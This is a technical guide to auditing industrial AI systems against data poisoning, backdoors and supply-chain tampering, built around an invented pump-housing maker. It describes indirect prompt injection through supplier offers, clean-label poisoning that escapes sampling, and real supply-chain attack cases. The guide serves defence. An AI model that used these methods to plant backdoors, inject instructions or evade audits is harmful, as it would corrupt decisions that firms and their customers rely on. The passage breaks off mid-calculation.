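| Labelling | Who decided that a housing was sound, and who checked? | Labelling instructions, labellers' names, history of changes | Have an independent inspector relabel a sample without seeing the old labels | That correctly labelled images are free of subtle alterations |
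| Training environment | Could one person alter a training run unnoticed? | Access lists, approvals, records of each run | Repeat one run from the archived data and settings | That the archived data were clean |
| Model files | Is the model on the line the one that the firm approved? | Origin, file format, approved checksum | Compute the checksum of the live file and compare | That the approved file had no backdoor |
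| Surrounding software and settings | Who can change the rejection threshold? | Software inventory, history of changes to settings | Compare the live settings with the approved ones | That the software has no undiscovered flaws |
| Connection to machines or purchasing | What could an intruder reach through the model? | Network plan, account permissions | Attempt a forbidden command from a test account | That nobody will open a temporary connection later |
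| Human override | Can operators overrule the model, and do they? | Training records, counts of overrides | Put marked defective housings through an ordinary shift | That operators would spot a subtler error |
| Fallback | How does the factory work without the model? | Written procedure, backup copies, date of the last drill | Switch the model off for a shift | That staff would know when to switch it off |
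| Logs | Could the firm reconstruct a decision from six months ago? | Inputs, outputs, model versions, changes to settings | Reconstruct one; try to delete an entry from an ordinary account | That the recorded inputs were true |
| Supplier contracts | What must the supplier disclose, and may an auditor check it? | Contract clauses, past notifications | Request one promised document and time the reply | That the supplier's own suppliers are reliable |

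The evidence column deals mostly with procedures and the test column with results. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) also separates the two in its assessment questions. One question covers whether a team has a process for evaluating how a dataset was created, and another covers whether the data collection was appropriate. The answers are graded, so a team that has assigned responsibility for storing a dataset but has no complete plan for updating and retiring it gets partial credit. An auditor needs answers about both procedures and results, just as an audit of a control covers both its design and its operating effectiveness.

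An audit should first establish what the data is for, because the auditor can't judge the data without knowing its purpose. The practitioners interviewed for *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems* (2026) judged data by whether it supported a specific claim about the system, not by a universal checklist. Photographs from one foundry may be good evidence that an inspection camera works on that foundry's castings, but almost worthless as evidence that it works on a new supplier's.

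Schweighofer and colleagues require a written definition of where the system will operate, which inputs it accepts, and how to draw a test sample. They give the example of a model that detects scratches on painted metal parts, 80% of which are blue and the rest red. On a random sample, the model could reach 80% accuracy by classifying every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the sample contained equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy would require classifying at least 60% of the red parts correctly.

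At the invented firm, the foundries matter in the same way as the colours. If a saboteur made the camera pass every cracked housing from a foundry that supplies 3% of the castings, overall accuracy would fall by less than three percentage points. The auditor should therefore test each foundry's castings separately, which a tester concerned only with quality might not do.

**Data and labels.** *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, requires developers to document the origin of training and test data, assess the integrity of the sources, and record how people made the labels. VDE, a German association for electrical engineering, recommends clear guidelines and redundant labelling, in which several people label the same item. This protects against carelessness better than against bribery. If the labellers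 all work for the same contractor, one corrupt supervisor could influence them all, so at least one should be the hypothetical firm's own inspector.

The test images also need protection, and Schweighofer and colleagues say that even the developers should be unable to inspect them. They describe a pneumonia detector that used 112,120 chest X-rays from 30,805 patients. The researchers who built it had split the images at random, so the same patients appeared in both the training and validation data, and the model did well partly by memorising features of individual patients. Its performance dropped when they corrected the split. Photographs of the same housing would cause the same problem if they were divided between the two sets. There is also a security risk, because anyone who can edit both the training and test labels can make a poisoned model look perfect.

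**Override and fallback.** CISA advises operators to compare a system's false alarms with the base rate of real faults. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 housings at the invented firm are cracked, and that the camera catches 95% of these but also rejects 2% of the sound ones. It will reject about 48 cracked housings and 199 sound ones. An operator who overrules a rejection will be right about four times out of five, and may soon start overruling without looking. A high number of overrides is poor evidence of careful supervision, so the auditor has to check which housings the operators let through.

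A fallback can also fail when the firm needs it. CISA recommends fixed thresholds for returning to non-AI systems and a known good state to restore from. It also warns that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. NCSC points out that a model may not report a jump in its own error rate, so somebody has to measure this separately. If a forecasting model learns from new data every week and false delivery dates started to arrive in March, a backup from April will contain a model that has already learned from them.

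**Logs.** CISA wants an AI system to have its own identity in the logs, distinct from those of human users and ordinary machines. Without this, an auditor could not tell whether a planner or the model had changed an order. Schweighofer and colleagues found in their audits that one typical mistake is failing to log when the fallback switched on, which removes one of the better clues that something went wrong.

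An auditor can reach firmer conclusions about some parts of the table than about others. *Towards Auditable AI Systems* (Berghoff, Böddinghaus et al., 2022) scored aspects of AI systems from 0 to 10 by how well auditors could examine them. Traceability and risk management scored highest, because existing audit methods largely covered them. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability still needed the most work. The scores were rough estimates based on talks at a 2021 workshop, and methods have improved since. But the order still seems plausible, because an auditor can check a contract or an access list completely but can test only a tiny share of the images a camera might see.

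### What the published catalogues cover

Auditors can draw questions from four documents published in 2025, though these were written for different readers. CISA's guidance is voluntary and is meant for operators of critical infrastructure. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber security agency, wrote *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025) for any organisation that develops or deploys AI or machine-learning systems. It covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services, and includes a key question for each risk.

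QUAIDAL, a catalogue from Germany's BSI, deals only with training data. It maps ten quality criteria, including representativeness and diversity, to 143 metrics and methods, according to heise online's *Data quality*. BSI published it as a draft in July 2025 and invited additions. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a notice from a regional industry association, the catalogue is aimed mainly at providers of systems that EU law classes as high-risk, and is also available in machine-readable form. A developer could build some of the checks into the software that prepares the data.

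TÜV AUSTRIA's catalogue is the closest of the four to a working audit programme, and the company's auditors have used it on systems in production. Its functional requirements have 13 sections, from use-case definition to user documentation. Schweighofer and colleagues list typical mistakes for each, such as a test set too small to support a conclusion, or technical documents with no change history. The catalogue also has requirements for secure software, ethics and data privacy. It isn't meant to cover security completely, and systems with relevant risks need separate certification under standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security or IEC 62443 for industrial control systems.

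All four treat good data as necessary for a sound system. CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and TÜV AUSTRIA also call for tests before use, monitoring afterwards, and ordinary security measures such as access controls. Both government guides tell buyers to specify in the contract what a vendor may do with their data.

There is much less on poisoning. CISA's 25-page document mentions it twice, once as a danger to data and once as an attack to include in threat models, but doesn't suggest a test. For manipulated inputs, TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors require an assessment of possible attacks and defences and a trial with current attack algorithms, but Schweighofer and colleagues leave data poisoning to future work. A camera could therefore do well in the trial with manipulated photographs even if nobody had checked its training data for poisoning.

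According to heise online's report on QUAIDAL, BSI considers resistance to manipulation as important as correct and complete data, but the report gives no metric for this resistance. Measures of accuracy or completeness could reveal crude label flipping but would probably miss a clean-label attack.

The Australian Signals Directorate goes furthest, asking "How do you ensure your training data has not been maliciously tampered with?" and posing a similar question about models. It says that poisoning is hard to detect, especially when the data were compromised at the source, and that prevention is often more effective. One of its suggestions is to train several models on different datasets or subsets and investigate any that behave differently. This could expose a bad batch from one labeller, but it would work less well if a foundry's manipulated photographs were spread evenly across the subsets,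 because every model would learn the same thing. The guidance gives no detection rates and no threshold for treating a difference between models as suspicious.

The same publication cites 2025 research in which about 25% of organisations had been victims of data poisoning, but it does not explain how they identified the poisoning. Because poisoning is hard to detect, the figure may include ordinary data errors or incidents that a specialist would classify differently. Using the figure as a probability in a risk assessment would therefore be unwise.

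The agencies also disagree about explanation methods, which try to show why a model gave a particular answer. The Australian Signals Directorate expects them to make model poisoning easier to identify. BSI is more doubtful, and its overview of its own work, *Artificial Intelligence*, refers to a 2025 white paper on problems that make after-the-fact explanations questionable for assessments. Schweighofer and colleagues take a middle position that seems sensible for an auditor. They use explanations to find faults, such as reliance on a watermark, but reject them as proof that a model relies on the right features. An explanation showing that the camera responds to a foundry's casting mark gives the auditor a good reason to investigate, but one that highlights the crack reveals little about what the camera would do when a trigger is present.

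Factories also have a problem with standards. CISA observes that current international AI standards mostly suit office IT, while BSI says that standards for conventional IT can't be transferred directly to AI. So a firm that only promises to follow one of these standards has not given the auditor usable criteria for poisoning, and the firm and auditor will have to write some. At the invented firm, one criterion might be that nobody who can edit training labels can also edit test labels. Another might require a second check whenever one outside party has contributed more than 1% of the training records, the level at which Ozbek and colleagues saw one detector's performance collapse. The firm would have to add up each party's contributions, since an attacker could send many small batches.

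### A model sealed inside a purchased camera

Suppose the invented firm buys a second inspection camera with a built-in model, and the vendor treats the training data and the model file as trade secrets. The auditor can still examine the camera's purpose, settings, network connection, override, fallback and logs, but may have to rely on the vendor's statements about the data, the labelling and the training environment.

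The best time to improve this position is before the purchase. CISA advises buyers to demand details of the AI features, a software bill of materials, and the location where the models are hosted. The vendor should also promise to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator decide when to disable AI features. Buyers should ask whether the product can work on the premises without a continuous internet connection. The auditor can check the answer by disconnecting the camera from the internet and seeing whether it still inspects housings.

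Regulation may not provide the missing evidence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that fully validating the quality of training data often requires more access than companies must give under current policy. Without that access, auditors have to test the system from the outside, using sound and cracked housings from every foundry, and repeat the tests after each software update. These tests can establish the system's ordinary error rate, but they would reveal a backdoor only if a test housing happened to carry the trigger.

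A separate physical check would help the invented firm more than further tests of this kind. NCSC suggests limiting a model's influence with components that don't use machine learning. The firm could pressure-test a random 2% of the housings that the camera passes. If sabotage let 200 cracked housings through in a year, the chance of catching at least one would be about 98%, assuming the pressure test finds every crack. With only 20, it would be about 33%. The firm might therefore test a larger share from foundries that have a motive to cheat. The auditor should state in the audit report that they did not examine the camera's training, and should not treat a good test score as a substitute for doing so.

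### A hosted language model that reads supplier offers

In the second case, the model runs on a vendor's servers. The hypothetical firm uploads suppliers' offers, and a buyer receives a summary and a suggested ranking. The suppliers write the model's input, and each benefits from a higher ranking. The Australian Signals Directorate describes the main danger as indirect prompt injection, in which a model mistakes part of its data for an instruction. A supplier could put such an instruction in its offer without having access to the firm's computers.

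The auditor can test for this with pairs of artificial offers that are identical except that one contains a harmless instruction, such as a request to include a certain word in the summary. One attempt per pair is not enough because developers usually build some randomness into language models, as CISA explains, so the same offer can produce different summaries. If an instruction worked 5% of the time, ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of revealing it, and 59 attempts would raise that chance to about 95%. Even then, a pass would apply only to the wordings the auditor tried.

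The vendor may also replace the model without the customer noticing. To detect this, the example firm can keep a fixed set of old offers, run them through the model regularly and compare the results with earlier ones. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends this kind of check for live models. Some variation is normal, so the firm should look for a lasting change in the rankings rather than expect identical wording.

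Confidentiality matters more here than with the camera, because offers contain prices and designs. The contract can forbid the vendor to train on them. To check compliance, a firm could ask whether a particular offer was in the training data, but *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* points out that nobody can verify the answer without access to those data. The auditor can at least check what data leave the firm. CISA recommends logging access to AI services, tracking outgoing data, and inspecting prompts for material that should stay inside.

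The most effective safeguard is to limit what the model can do. If its account can read offers but can't place orders, change supplier records or send email, a successful injection can only mislead the buyer. The buyer should read the top-ranked offers in full, and a few chosen at random from the bottom of the list. Otherwise a supplier could benefit from an instruction that ranked its competitors lower, and nobody would open their offers.

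### A model retrained remotely by an integrator

In the third case, an integrator connects to the invented firm's network each month, collects new photographs, retrains the camera model on its own computers and installs the result. The integrator controls the training and the model file, and it has permanent access to the factory's network. An intruder who broke into the integrator's network could use the same access.

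CISA prefers that the factory push data out and that the AI provider have no lasting access to the network. Any necessary remote access should go through the factory's existing protected entry point, such as a jump host, a guarded computer that all outside sessions must pass through. The invented firm could send the photographs to the integrator, receive a model file in return, and have its own staff test and install it. The auditor could then compare the file the integrator delivered, the one the firm tested, and the one installed on the production line. If the integrator installs models directly, the auditor should ask for the session records and look for installations that don't match an approved update.

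Each retraining also puts the earlier test results out of date. Schweighofer and colleagues stress that a statistical guarantee holds only for the parameters that the auditor tested. Repeating the test each month is necessary, but it increases the chance that an inadequate model will pass by luck at least once. If every month's model falls just short of the requirement and each test has a 5% chance of passing it, the chance of approving at least one inadequate model over 12 independent tests is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%.

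Schweighofer and colleagues propose dividing the permitted error among the updates in advance. With 5% split equally over 12 months, the first model has to pass at about 0.42%. If it passes, its share carries over and the second model has to pass at 0.83%; otherwise that share is lost. The method controls the risk over the whole year, but the early tests need far more housings than a single test at 5% would. A firm that can't supply them would do better to retrain less often.

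The hypothetical firm should keep the test housings on site, where the integrator can't see them, and include some with rare defects from earlier years. Neural networks can lose old abilities when they learn from new data, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If the camera suddenly stops recognising one foundry's cracks after an update, the cause could be forgetting or sabotage, and the test alone can't show which. Either way, the firm should go back to the previous model while somebody investigates.

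To tell the two apart, the auditor would need the integrator's training data, settings and access records for that month. The Australian Signals Directorate lists audit rights among the terms customers can include in their contracts. The invented firm's contract should extend those rights to the integrator's training environment and require the integrator to keep the records for at least as long as the camera uses the model.

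## Evidence of where data and models came from

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a dataset, model or piece of software. Provenance records, such as an integrator's training records, help an auditor only if the auditor can tell whether someone has altered them. Software engineers protect these records with hashes and digital signatures, document how they made a program in a build record, and list its components in a bill of materials. These methods, developed for ordinary programs, work less well for datasets and models.

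### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed to resist deliberate forgery. SHA-256, a common one, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single pixel of a photograph produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If an archive of labeled images has the same hash in June as in January, it holds the same images and labels.

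The invented pump-housing maker should keep its own copy of the January hash, from the day it tested its vision model, somewhere an attacker can't reach. Anyone who can replace a model on a download site can probably also replace the hash printed beside it. The sites are themselves targets. Fadilpašić (2026), in *This one was different from anything we had handled before*, reports that Hugging Face confirmed a cyberattack powered by an AI agent.

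A digital signature links a hash to an identity. The signer keeps a private key $sk$ secret and publishes a matching public key $pk$. For a file $m$ with hash $H(m)$, the signature $\sigma$ works like this:

$$\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_{sk}\big(H(m)\big), \qquad \mathrm{Verify}_{pk}\big(H(m), \sigma\big) \in \{\text{valid}, \text{invalid}\}$$

Anyone can run the check, but only someone with the private key can produce a signature that passes it. If the file changes, its hash changes and the check fails.

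Few developers sign their uploads to Hugging Face. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, attribute this to the work of managing private keys, which is tedious and error-prone. They recommend Sigstore, a free service whose keys expire shortly after use, so there is no long-lived key to steal.

A model often consists of many files. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes the usual way to cover them all with one signature, which is to sign a manifest listing every file's path and hash. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announces the April 2025 release of a tool that signs models of any format and size. A specification, OMS, followed in June from OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025,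 according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle site has also integrated OMS.

Many models still have no signature. Cesarano and Monperrus cite research that found that provenance details on Hugging Face are often incomplete and rarely signed. If the publisher never signed the vision model that the hypothetical firm uses, the auditor can show that the file hasn't changed since the firm downloaded it, but not that it matches what the publisher released.

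In 2024, Chaudhuri and colleagues had not settled whether to record only a dataset's address or to encode every entry cryptographically. A hash tree is one way to encode every entry. The firm hashes each image together with its label, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. With 100,000 images, 17 further hashes are enough to prove that a particular image and label belong to the set, because 17 rounds of pairing can cover $2^{17}$, or 131,072, images. The labelling contractor could prove what it delivered for one disputed housing without disclosing the other 99,999 images. The dataset of delivery reports is never finished, so the firm would have to freeze and hash a copy at each weekly retraining.

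### Build records and the SLSA levels

A build turns source code into a finished program, and a build record lists the system, source and settings used. Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework that Google derived from its internal controls and gave to OpenSSF. Its *Build* track defines four levels.

| Level | Requirement | Protection against tampering |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | None |
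| L1 | A build record exists | None, since forging the record is trivial |
| L2 | A hosted build service creates and signs the record | Against changes after the build |
| L3 | The service also isolates builds from one another and from the signing key | Against changes during the build as well |

Version 1.2, which SLSA (2025) announced in November 2025, added a separate track for how people write, review and manage the source code.

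Chaudhuri and colleagues treat training as a kind of build, with the datasets, code and training framework as inputs and the model as the output. Google was adopting the SLSA format for its models, but found the higher levels hard to reach because training takes a long time and is difficult to isolate. Some training software lets engineers load new data into a run that has already started.

There are several ways to record what a run actually used. The software that loads datasets can log each one, but it misses data that arrives by another route. Low-level file logs miss less, but matching them to particular datasets is often hard. The most reliable option is a sandbox, a closed environment that admits only declared inputs. Google would have to get every team to use the sandbox, whereas the hypothetical firm has to persuade only one integrator and could write the requirement into the contract.

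### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials lists what is in a system. In 2023, CISA called for software bills of materials to include AI models and the data they depend on (Institute for Security and Technology, *Driving AI Transparency*, 2026). In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published detailed guidance on the minimum elements for such a list. The elements fall into seven groups: the list itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security properties and performance indicators.

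For each model, the list should include a version, a hash, the producer, and any earlier model it derives from. For each dataset, it should include a hash and an account of who collected, processed and labelled the data. The author signs the list and enters "unknown" for the hash of any model file they can't access. These entries are useful to an auditor because they show where evidence is missing.

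The guidance is voluntary, and ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, expects it to change as the technology does (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026). The guidance supplements the general requirements for software, which CISA and its partners updated in July in *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). The G7 group doesn't prescribe a file format, but the two common ones, SPDX and CycloneDX, both have fields for models and datasets.

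A list is mainly useful for finding everything that a bad ingredient has reached. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found 1,008 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset behind many image generators. They recommended withdrawing the models trained on it, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that no software connected the dataset to those models. If the invented firm caught a labeller taking bribes, it would need to know within hours which models were trained on that person's labels.

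A bill of materials is only a statement by its author. If the integrator leaves out a dataset, the list will still look complete, so the auditor should compare it with the file logs of the training run.

### One image from camera to production line

Suppose the hypothetical firm's camera photographs a cracked housing for the training set. The table lists the strictest records the firm could reasonably keep of that image at each stage.

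| Step | Record | Alteration it would expose | Alteration it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Hash of the photograph with time and serial number, signed by the camera | Somebody edits the stored photograph | Somebody puts a different housing under the lens |
| Label | Labeller's signature over the label and the photograph's hash | Somebody later changes "defective" to "sound" | The labeller writes "sound" in the first place |
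| Dataset | Signed root hash of all images and labels | Somebody adds, removes or swaps an image after approval | Somebody picks favourable images before approval |
| Training run | Signed record of the dataset, base model, code and settings | The integrator's staff train on an unapproved dataset | Somebody controls the system that writes the record |
| Model file | Signed hash of the finished model | Somebody edits the parameters after signing | The model learned a backdoor before signing |
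| Deployed model | Comparison of the live file with the approved hash | Somebody swaps the file on the line | Somebody changes the rejection threshold |

The records have to refer to one another. If a labeller signed only the word "sound", anybody could attach that signature to a different photograph. The photographs also need consecutive numbers so that a gap reveals when one is missing, which a hash can't do.

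Legitimate processing can also change a file's hash, as when the firm crops and resizes each photograph before training. Chaudhuri and colleagues advise saving processed data as a separate dataset with a link to the original. Cropping gives the same result every time if the software and settings stay the same, so the auditor can repeat it and compare the hashes.

### Valid signatures on false data

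Most of the tampering in the right-hand column of the table happens before anyone signs. This is the central limit of provenance, because a valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this file but can't show that its contents are true. If a foundry ships castings on 9 March and signs a report that says 5 March, the signature will be valid and the invented firm's forecasting model will be trained on the false date.

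Signing is still worthwhile because the foundry can't change its report later or plausibly deny having sent it, which gives the invented firm good evidence if the lie is discovered. This might deter a foundry that wants to keep its contract, but it won't deter an intruder who signs with somebody else's key.

Provenance could have exposed many older software attacks. In December 2022, attackers uploaded a package to the public index of Python software under the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used training library. Some users of PyTorch's test versions installed the malicious package instead. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) mention in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that the attack could steal SSH keys, which engineers use to log in to other computers. A check for an L2 build record would have stopped the attack, since the attackers couldn't have produced a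 record showing that their package was built from PyTorch's own source.

In December 2024, attackers exploited a flaw in the publishing process of Ultralytics, which makes object-detection software, and released versions that secretly mined cryptocurrency. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes how users noticed a discrepancy in the published package and reported it. Developers of other projects that used the software found the mining code running in their own applications.

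LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to language models, suffered two attacks in 2026. In March, attackers published two malicious versions that stole cloud passwords and SSH keys. In a notice reproduced in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, the company said it believed the attackers got in through a security scanner in its build process. Customers who ran the official ready-made image were safe because it locked its components to specific versions. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) then published hashes of the versions the company had verified.

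A larger attack began on 11 May 2026 with TanStack, a set of tools for building websites. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) reports that it started with 84 malicious releases across 42 packages and then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The attackers got their code into TanStack's genuine build process and used its signing identity, so the resulting build records were valid and correctly named the builder, the source and the procedure.

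The build service met only L2, although some reports said that the packages had reached L3. The isolation that L3 requires would have blocked this route. Both build runs that published malicious packages had also failed, and an alert for such releases could have exposed the attack within minutes. SLSA notes that standard tools for verifying build records do not check whether the run succeeded.

The second attack on LiteLLM started with a key that an employee accidentally published in May. The company noticed but forgot to revoke it. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), the attackers used the key on 10 October to take control of the company's code repositories. On 21 October, they pointed the release process at a lookalike repository whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen, and published a version that stole credentials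 and installed a backdoor. An outside researcher reported it 27 minutes later, and the Python index blocked it after an hour and 44 minutes.

LiteLLM normally required each release to be approved from an account locked to a physical device in its office. It had relaxed this rule earlier that week to allow more frequent releases, and the attackers approved their own release with a second stolen account. LiteLLM said its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version. An audit a month earlier would have found the approval rule to be a good control. The attackers also deleted the records of their build runs, so an auditor should ask for copies that the build system's administrators can't erase.

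The attackers in the PyTorch, Ultralytics and LiteLLM cases seem to have wanted credentials or computing power and to have had no interest in what a model had learned. But someone with stolen credentials could overwrite the invented firm's model file or edit its labels.

### Checks that don't depend on the signer

One way to address the central limit is to measure the same thing independently. The invented firm can do this with its goods-in log. If a foundry a day's drive away reports dispatching castings on 5 March and they arrive on 10 March, the firm should ask where they were in between. It can also cut open a few housings that the labelling contractor marked "sound". These measurements don't rely on anybody's honesty except the firm's own, but they cover only what it can still observe, which excludes housings that went to customers last year.

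The firm can compare records from parties with different interests. The carrier logs when it collects the castings, so a foundry that falsifies its dispatch date would need the carrier's help to make the records match. The auditor has to check how the carrier got its date, though, because if the driver copied it from the foundry's paperwork, the carrier's record isn't independent evidence.

Independent rebuilders provide a similar check for software by building a package from the same source on their own machines. In the TanStack case, a clean rebuild would have differed from the poisoned package. A rebuild can't help if the source itself is malicious, because everyone will build the same malicious program.

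### Repeating or verifying a training run

The equivalent check for a model would be to train it again and compare the hashes. This usually fails even when everybody is honest. Training software typically stores numbers with about seven significant digits, so the order of additions matters:

$$(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000 = 0, \qquad (100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1 = 1$$

In the first sum, rounding removes the 1. Graphics processors do thousands of additions at once and may combine the results in a different order each time. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that the tiny rounding differences grow over millions of training steps, and that a different driver or processor library can cause them too. Two runs done honestly can therefore end with different parameters, so a mismatch does not prove dishonesty.

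The invented firm has a better chance of repeating a training run exactly than a large AI laboratory does. Training libraries have settings that fix the order of calculations, though they slow training somewhat, and these can work for a small model retrained on the same machine with the same software. If the integrator used them and kept the machine's configuration, an exact repeat may be possible. The firm cannot repeat the original training of the downloaded vision model, because it has neither the data nor the money.

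When the process can't be repeated exactly, Cesarano and Monperrus suggest splitting it into steps. Some steps, such as preparing images or converting the finished model to another format, give identical results each time, so the auditor can check them by hash and verify only the training by other means. If the integrator trained only an adapter, the auditor can also confirm that the base model file matches the publisher's.

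An auditor can also repeat the training several times and check whether the delivered model's results fall within the normal spread. Suppose ten untampered runs miss between 12 and 18 of 300 cracked test housings. A delivered model that misses 40 needs an explanation. A result within the normal range, such as 15, doesn't rule out a backdoor.

A trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor, can also provide evidence about a training run by signing a statement of which program it ran. Cesarano and Monperrus consider this promising but not yet available for the largest training runs. Fine-tuning on 100,000 photographs is a far smaller job, so the method may be practical for it sooner.

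Even perfect verification would only show that the integrator trained the approved program on the approved data. If a bribed labeller had marked cracked housings as sound, repeating the training correctly would reproduce the same mistake. Verified training therefore protects the hypothetical firm against its integrator, but the firm still needs independent inspection to protect it against its labellers and foundries.

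### Settings, wrappers and hardware

A model's parameters only partly determine its output. The output also depends on the wrapper, which is the code that prepares the model's input and processes its answer, and, in a language model, on the prompt template, which is the fixed text that surrounds a user's request. Arif and colleagues changed the final output of 15 language and vision-language systems by altering only the wrapper and its settings file. Their attack required the victim to adopt both files from a malicious developer. Because the two files worked together, an auditor who inspected each one separately could miss the problem.

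Criminals already use public model repositories to distribute malicious models. In November 2026, the security firm malspark scanned 3.27 million of these repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) explains that the attack relied on the chat template, a small script in the model file that formats every prompt. An update on 26 November activated two of the models. A firm that had stored the hash of the earlier file would have noticed the change, but couldn't have told from the hash that the new version was dangerous.

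The hash of the invented firm's model file doesn't cover the camera's rejection threshold, so the inventory should include the threshold, the cropping settings, and the code that turns a score into a command to the gate. The inventory should also include the prompt template for the model that reads suppliers' offers.

The inventory should also record which versions the firm tested together, such as those of an adapter and its base model. Cesarano and Monperrus propose something like a software lockfile, which fixes the exact version of every component. If each inspection result also included the identifiers of the model and settings that produced it, the auditor could trace a bad decision to a particular change. A lockfile can't fix the version of a hosted language model, because the vendor can replace the model at any time.

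Hardware can undermine all these records. In *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, Geller (2026) reports a warning from the security firm Eclypsium that tampering with drivers or firmware, the basic software inside a device, can alter a model while it runs. The file on disk stays intact, so its hash still matches. The auditor can compare firmware versions with the manufacturer's list and run the same photographs through the production camera and a clean computer. Small differences in the scores may come from rounding, but if the two systems disagree about whether a housing is cracked, the firm should take the camera out of service until it knows why.

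## Finding poisoned records in training data

Hashes and signatures can't show whether the labelling contractor's labels were right in the first place, so somebody has to examine the records. An auditor who can't inspect all 100,000 of the invented pump-housing maker's training images can draw a random sample or use a statistical test to choose which images to inspect.

### Random samples

Suppose someone has poisoned 50 of the 100,000 images and the auditor draws 1,000 at random. Each poisoned image has a 1% chance of landing in the sample and a 99% chance of staying out. All 50 stay out with a probability of about $0.99^{50}$, or 60.5%, so the sample includes at least one with a probability of about 39.5%. For $N$ records, $K$ of them poisoned, and a sample of $n$, the formula is:

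$$P \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{K}$$

This treats the poisoned images as if they entered the sample independently of one another. That isn't quite true, but here the error is less than 0.01 percentage points. Setting $P$ to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives the sample needed for a 95% chance:

$$n \approx N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/K}\right) = 100{,}000 \times \left(1 - 0.05^{1/50}\right) \approx 5{,}800$$

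The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer recognises every poisoned image on sight. If the reviewer recognises only a share $r$ of them, the chance of catching a particular poisoned image falls from $n/N$ to $rn/N$, and the auditor needs a sample $1/r$ times as large. A reviewer who recognises one in ten would have to inspect about 58,000 images. If the reviewer recognises fewer than about 5.8%, even inspecting the whole archive would not give a 95% chance of finding at least one. The recognition rate could easily be lower than that in a clean-label attack, where the label is right and the photograph is only slightly altered.

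Sampling works much better for common errors. If careless labellers got 5% of the labels wrong, an auditor who checked 59 images would have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong label, and one who checked 1,000 could estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Rare errors are harder to rule out. If the auditor checks 1,000 labels from an archive of 100,000 and finds none wrong, the archive could still contain up to about 300 wrong labels, at 95% confidence. A quality manager might accept 300 scattered mistakes, but a saboteur who mislabelled 300 images of cracks in one foundry's parts could greatly weaken the model's ability to detect those cracks.

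The auditor can improve the odds by guessing where a saboteur would work. If all 50 poisoned images show castings from a foundry that supplied 3,000 of the photographs, a sample of about 175 from that foundry has a 95% chance of including at least one. But this only helps if the guess is right. Sampling every foundry at the same rate would bring the total sample back to about 5,800 images.

### What a screening test can add

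A screening test scores every record and flags the suspicious ones for a person to inspect. If a test flags 90% of poisoned images (its detection rate) and 1% of clean ones (its false-alarm rate), it would flag 45 poisoned images and about 1,000 clean ones at the invented firm. About one flagged image in 23 would be poisoned, while a random sample of the same size would contain an average of half a poisoned image. A reviewer who recognises only one poisoned image in ten would still have a 99% chance of catching at least one of the 45.

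The number of flags alone is weak evidence of poisoning. A clean archive would also produce about 1,000 flags, give or take 30 or so, and an auditor who saw 1,045 could not tell whether the archive was poisoned. The evidence comes from what a reviewer finds in the flagged images, so the firm should not treat a screening report as a finding until someone has examined them.

### Outlier tests

An outlier test estimates what normal records look like and flags those that are far from it. For a single measurement, such as the number of days between dispatch and arrival, the auditor computes the mean $m$ and the standard deviation $s$, and scores each record $x$ by its distance from the mean:

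$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{|x - m|}{s}$$

A common limit is 3 standard deviations from the mean. If the clean data follow a bell curve, about 270 in every 100,000 records exceed this limit. For photographs, the auditor would apply the same principle to many measurements at once.

The test relies on poisoned records being both rare and unusual. If there are many of them, they pull the mean towards their values and increase the standard deviation, which makes each one look more normal. Using the median instead of the mean reduces this problem. It doesn't help against an attacker who keeps every false value within the normal range, such as a foundry that subtracts one day from each delay it reports.

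### A regression example

To audit a forecasting model's training data, the auditor might screen records by the size of their residuals. A residual is the gap between a recorded value and the model's prediction. This method can go wrong even with five records.

Suppose the invented firm predicts delivery time from order size. Four honest records show that 1,000 castings took one week, 2,000 took two, 3,000 took three and 4,000 took four. As points, these are (1,1), (2,2), (3,3) and (4,4), and the best line through them has a slope of 1. The foundry then adds a false record of 10,000 castings delivered in four weeks, the point (10,4). The mean of $x$ is now 4 and the mean of $y$ is 2.8, so the usual least-squares formula gives:

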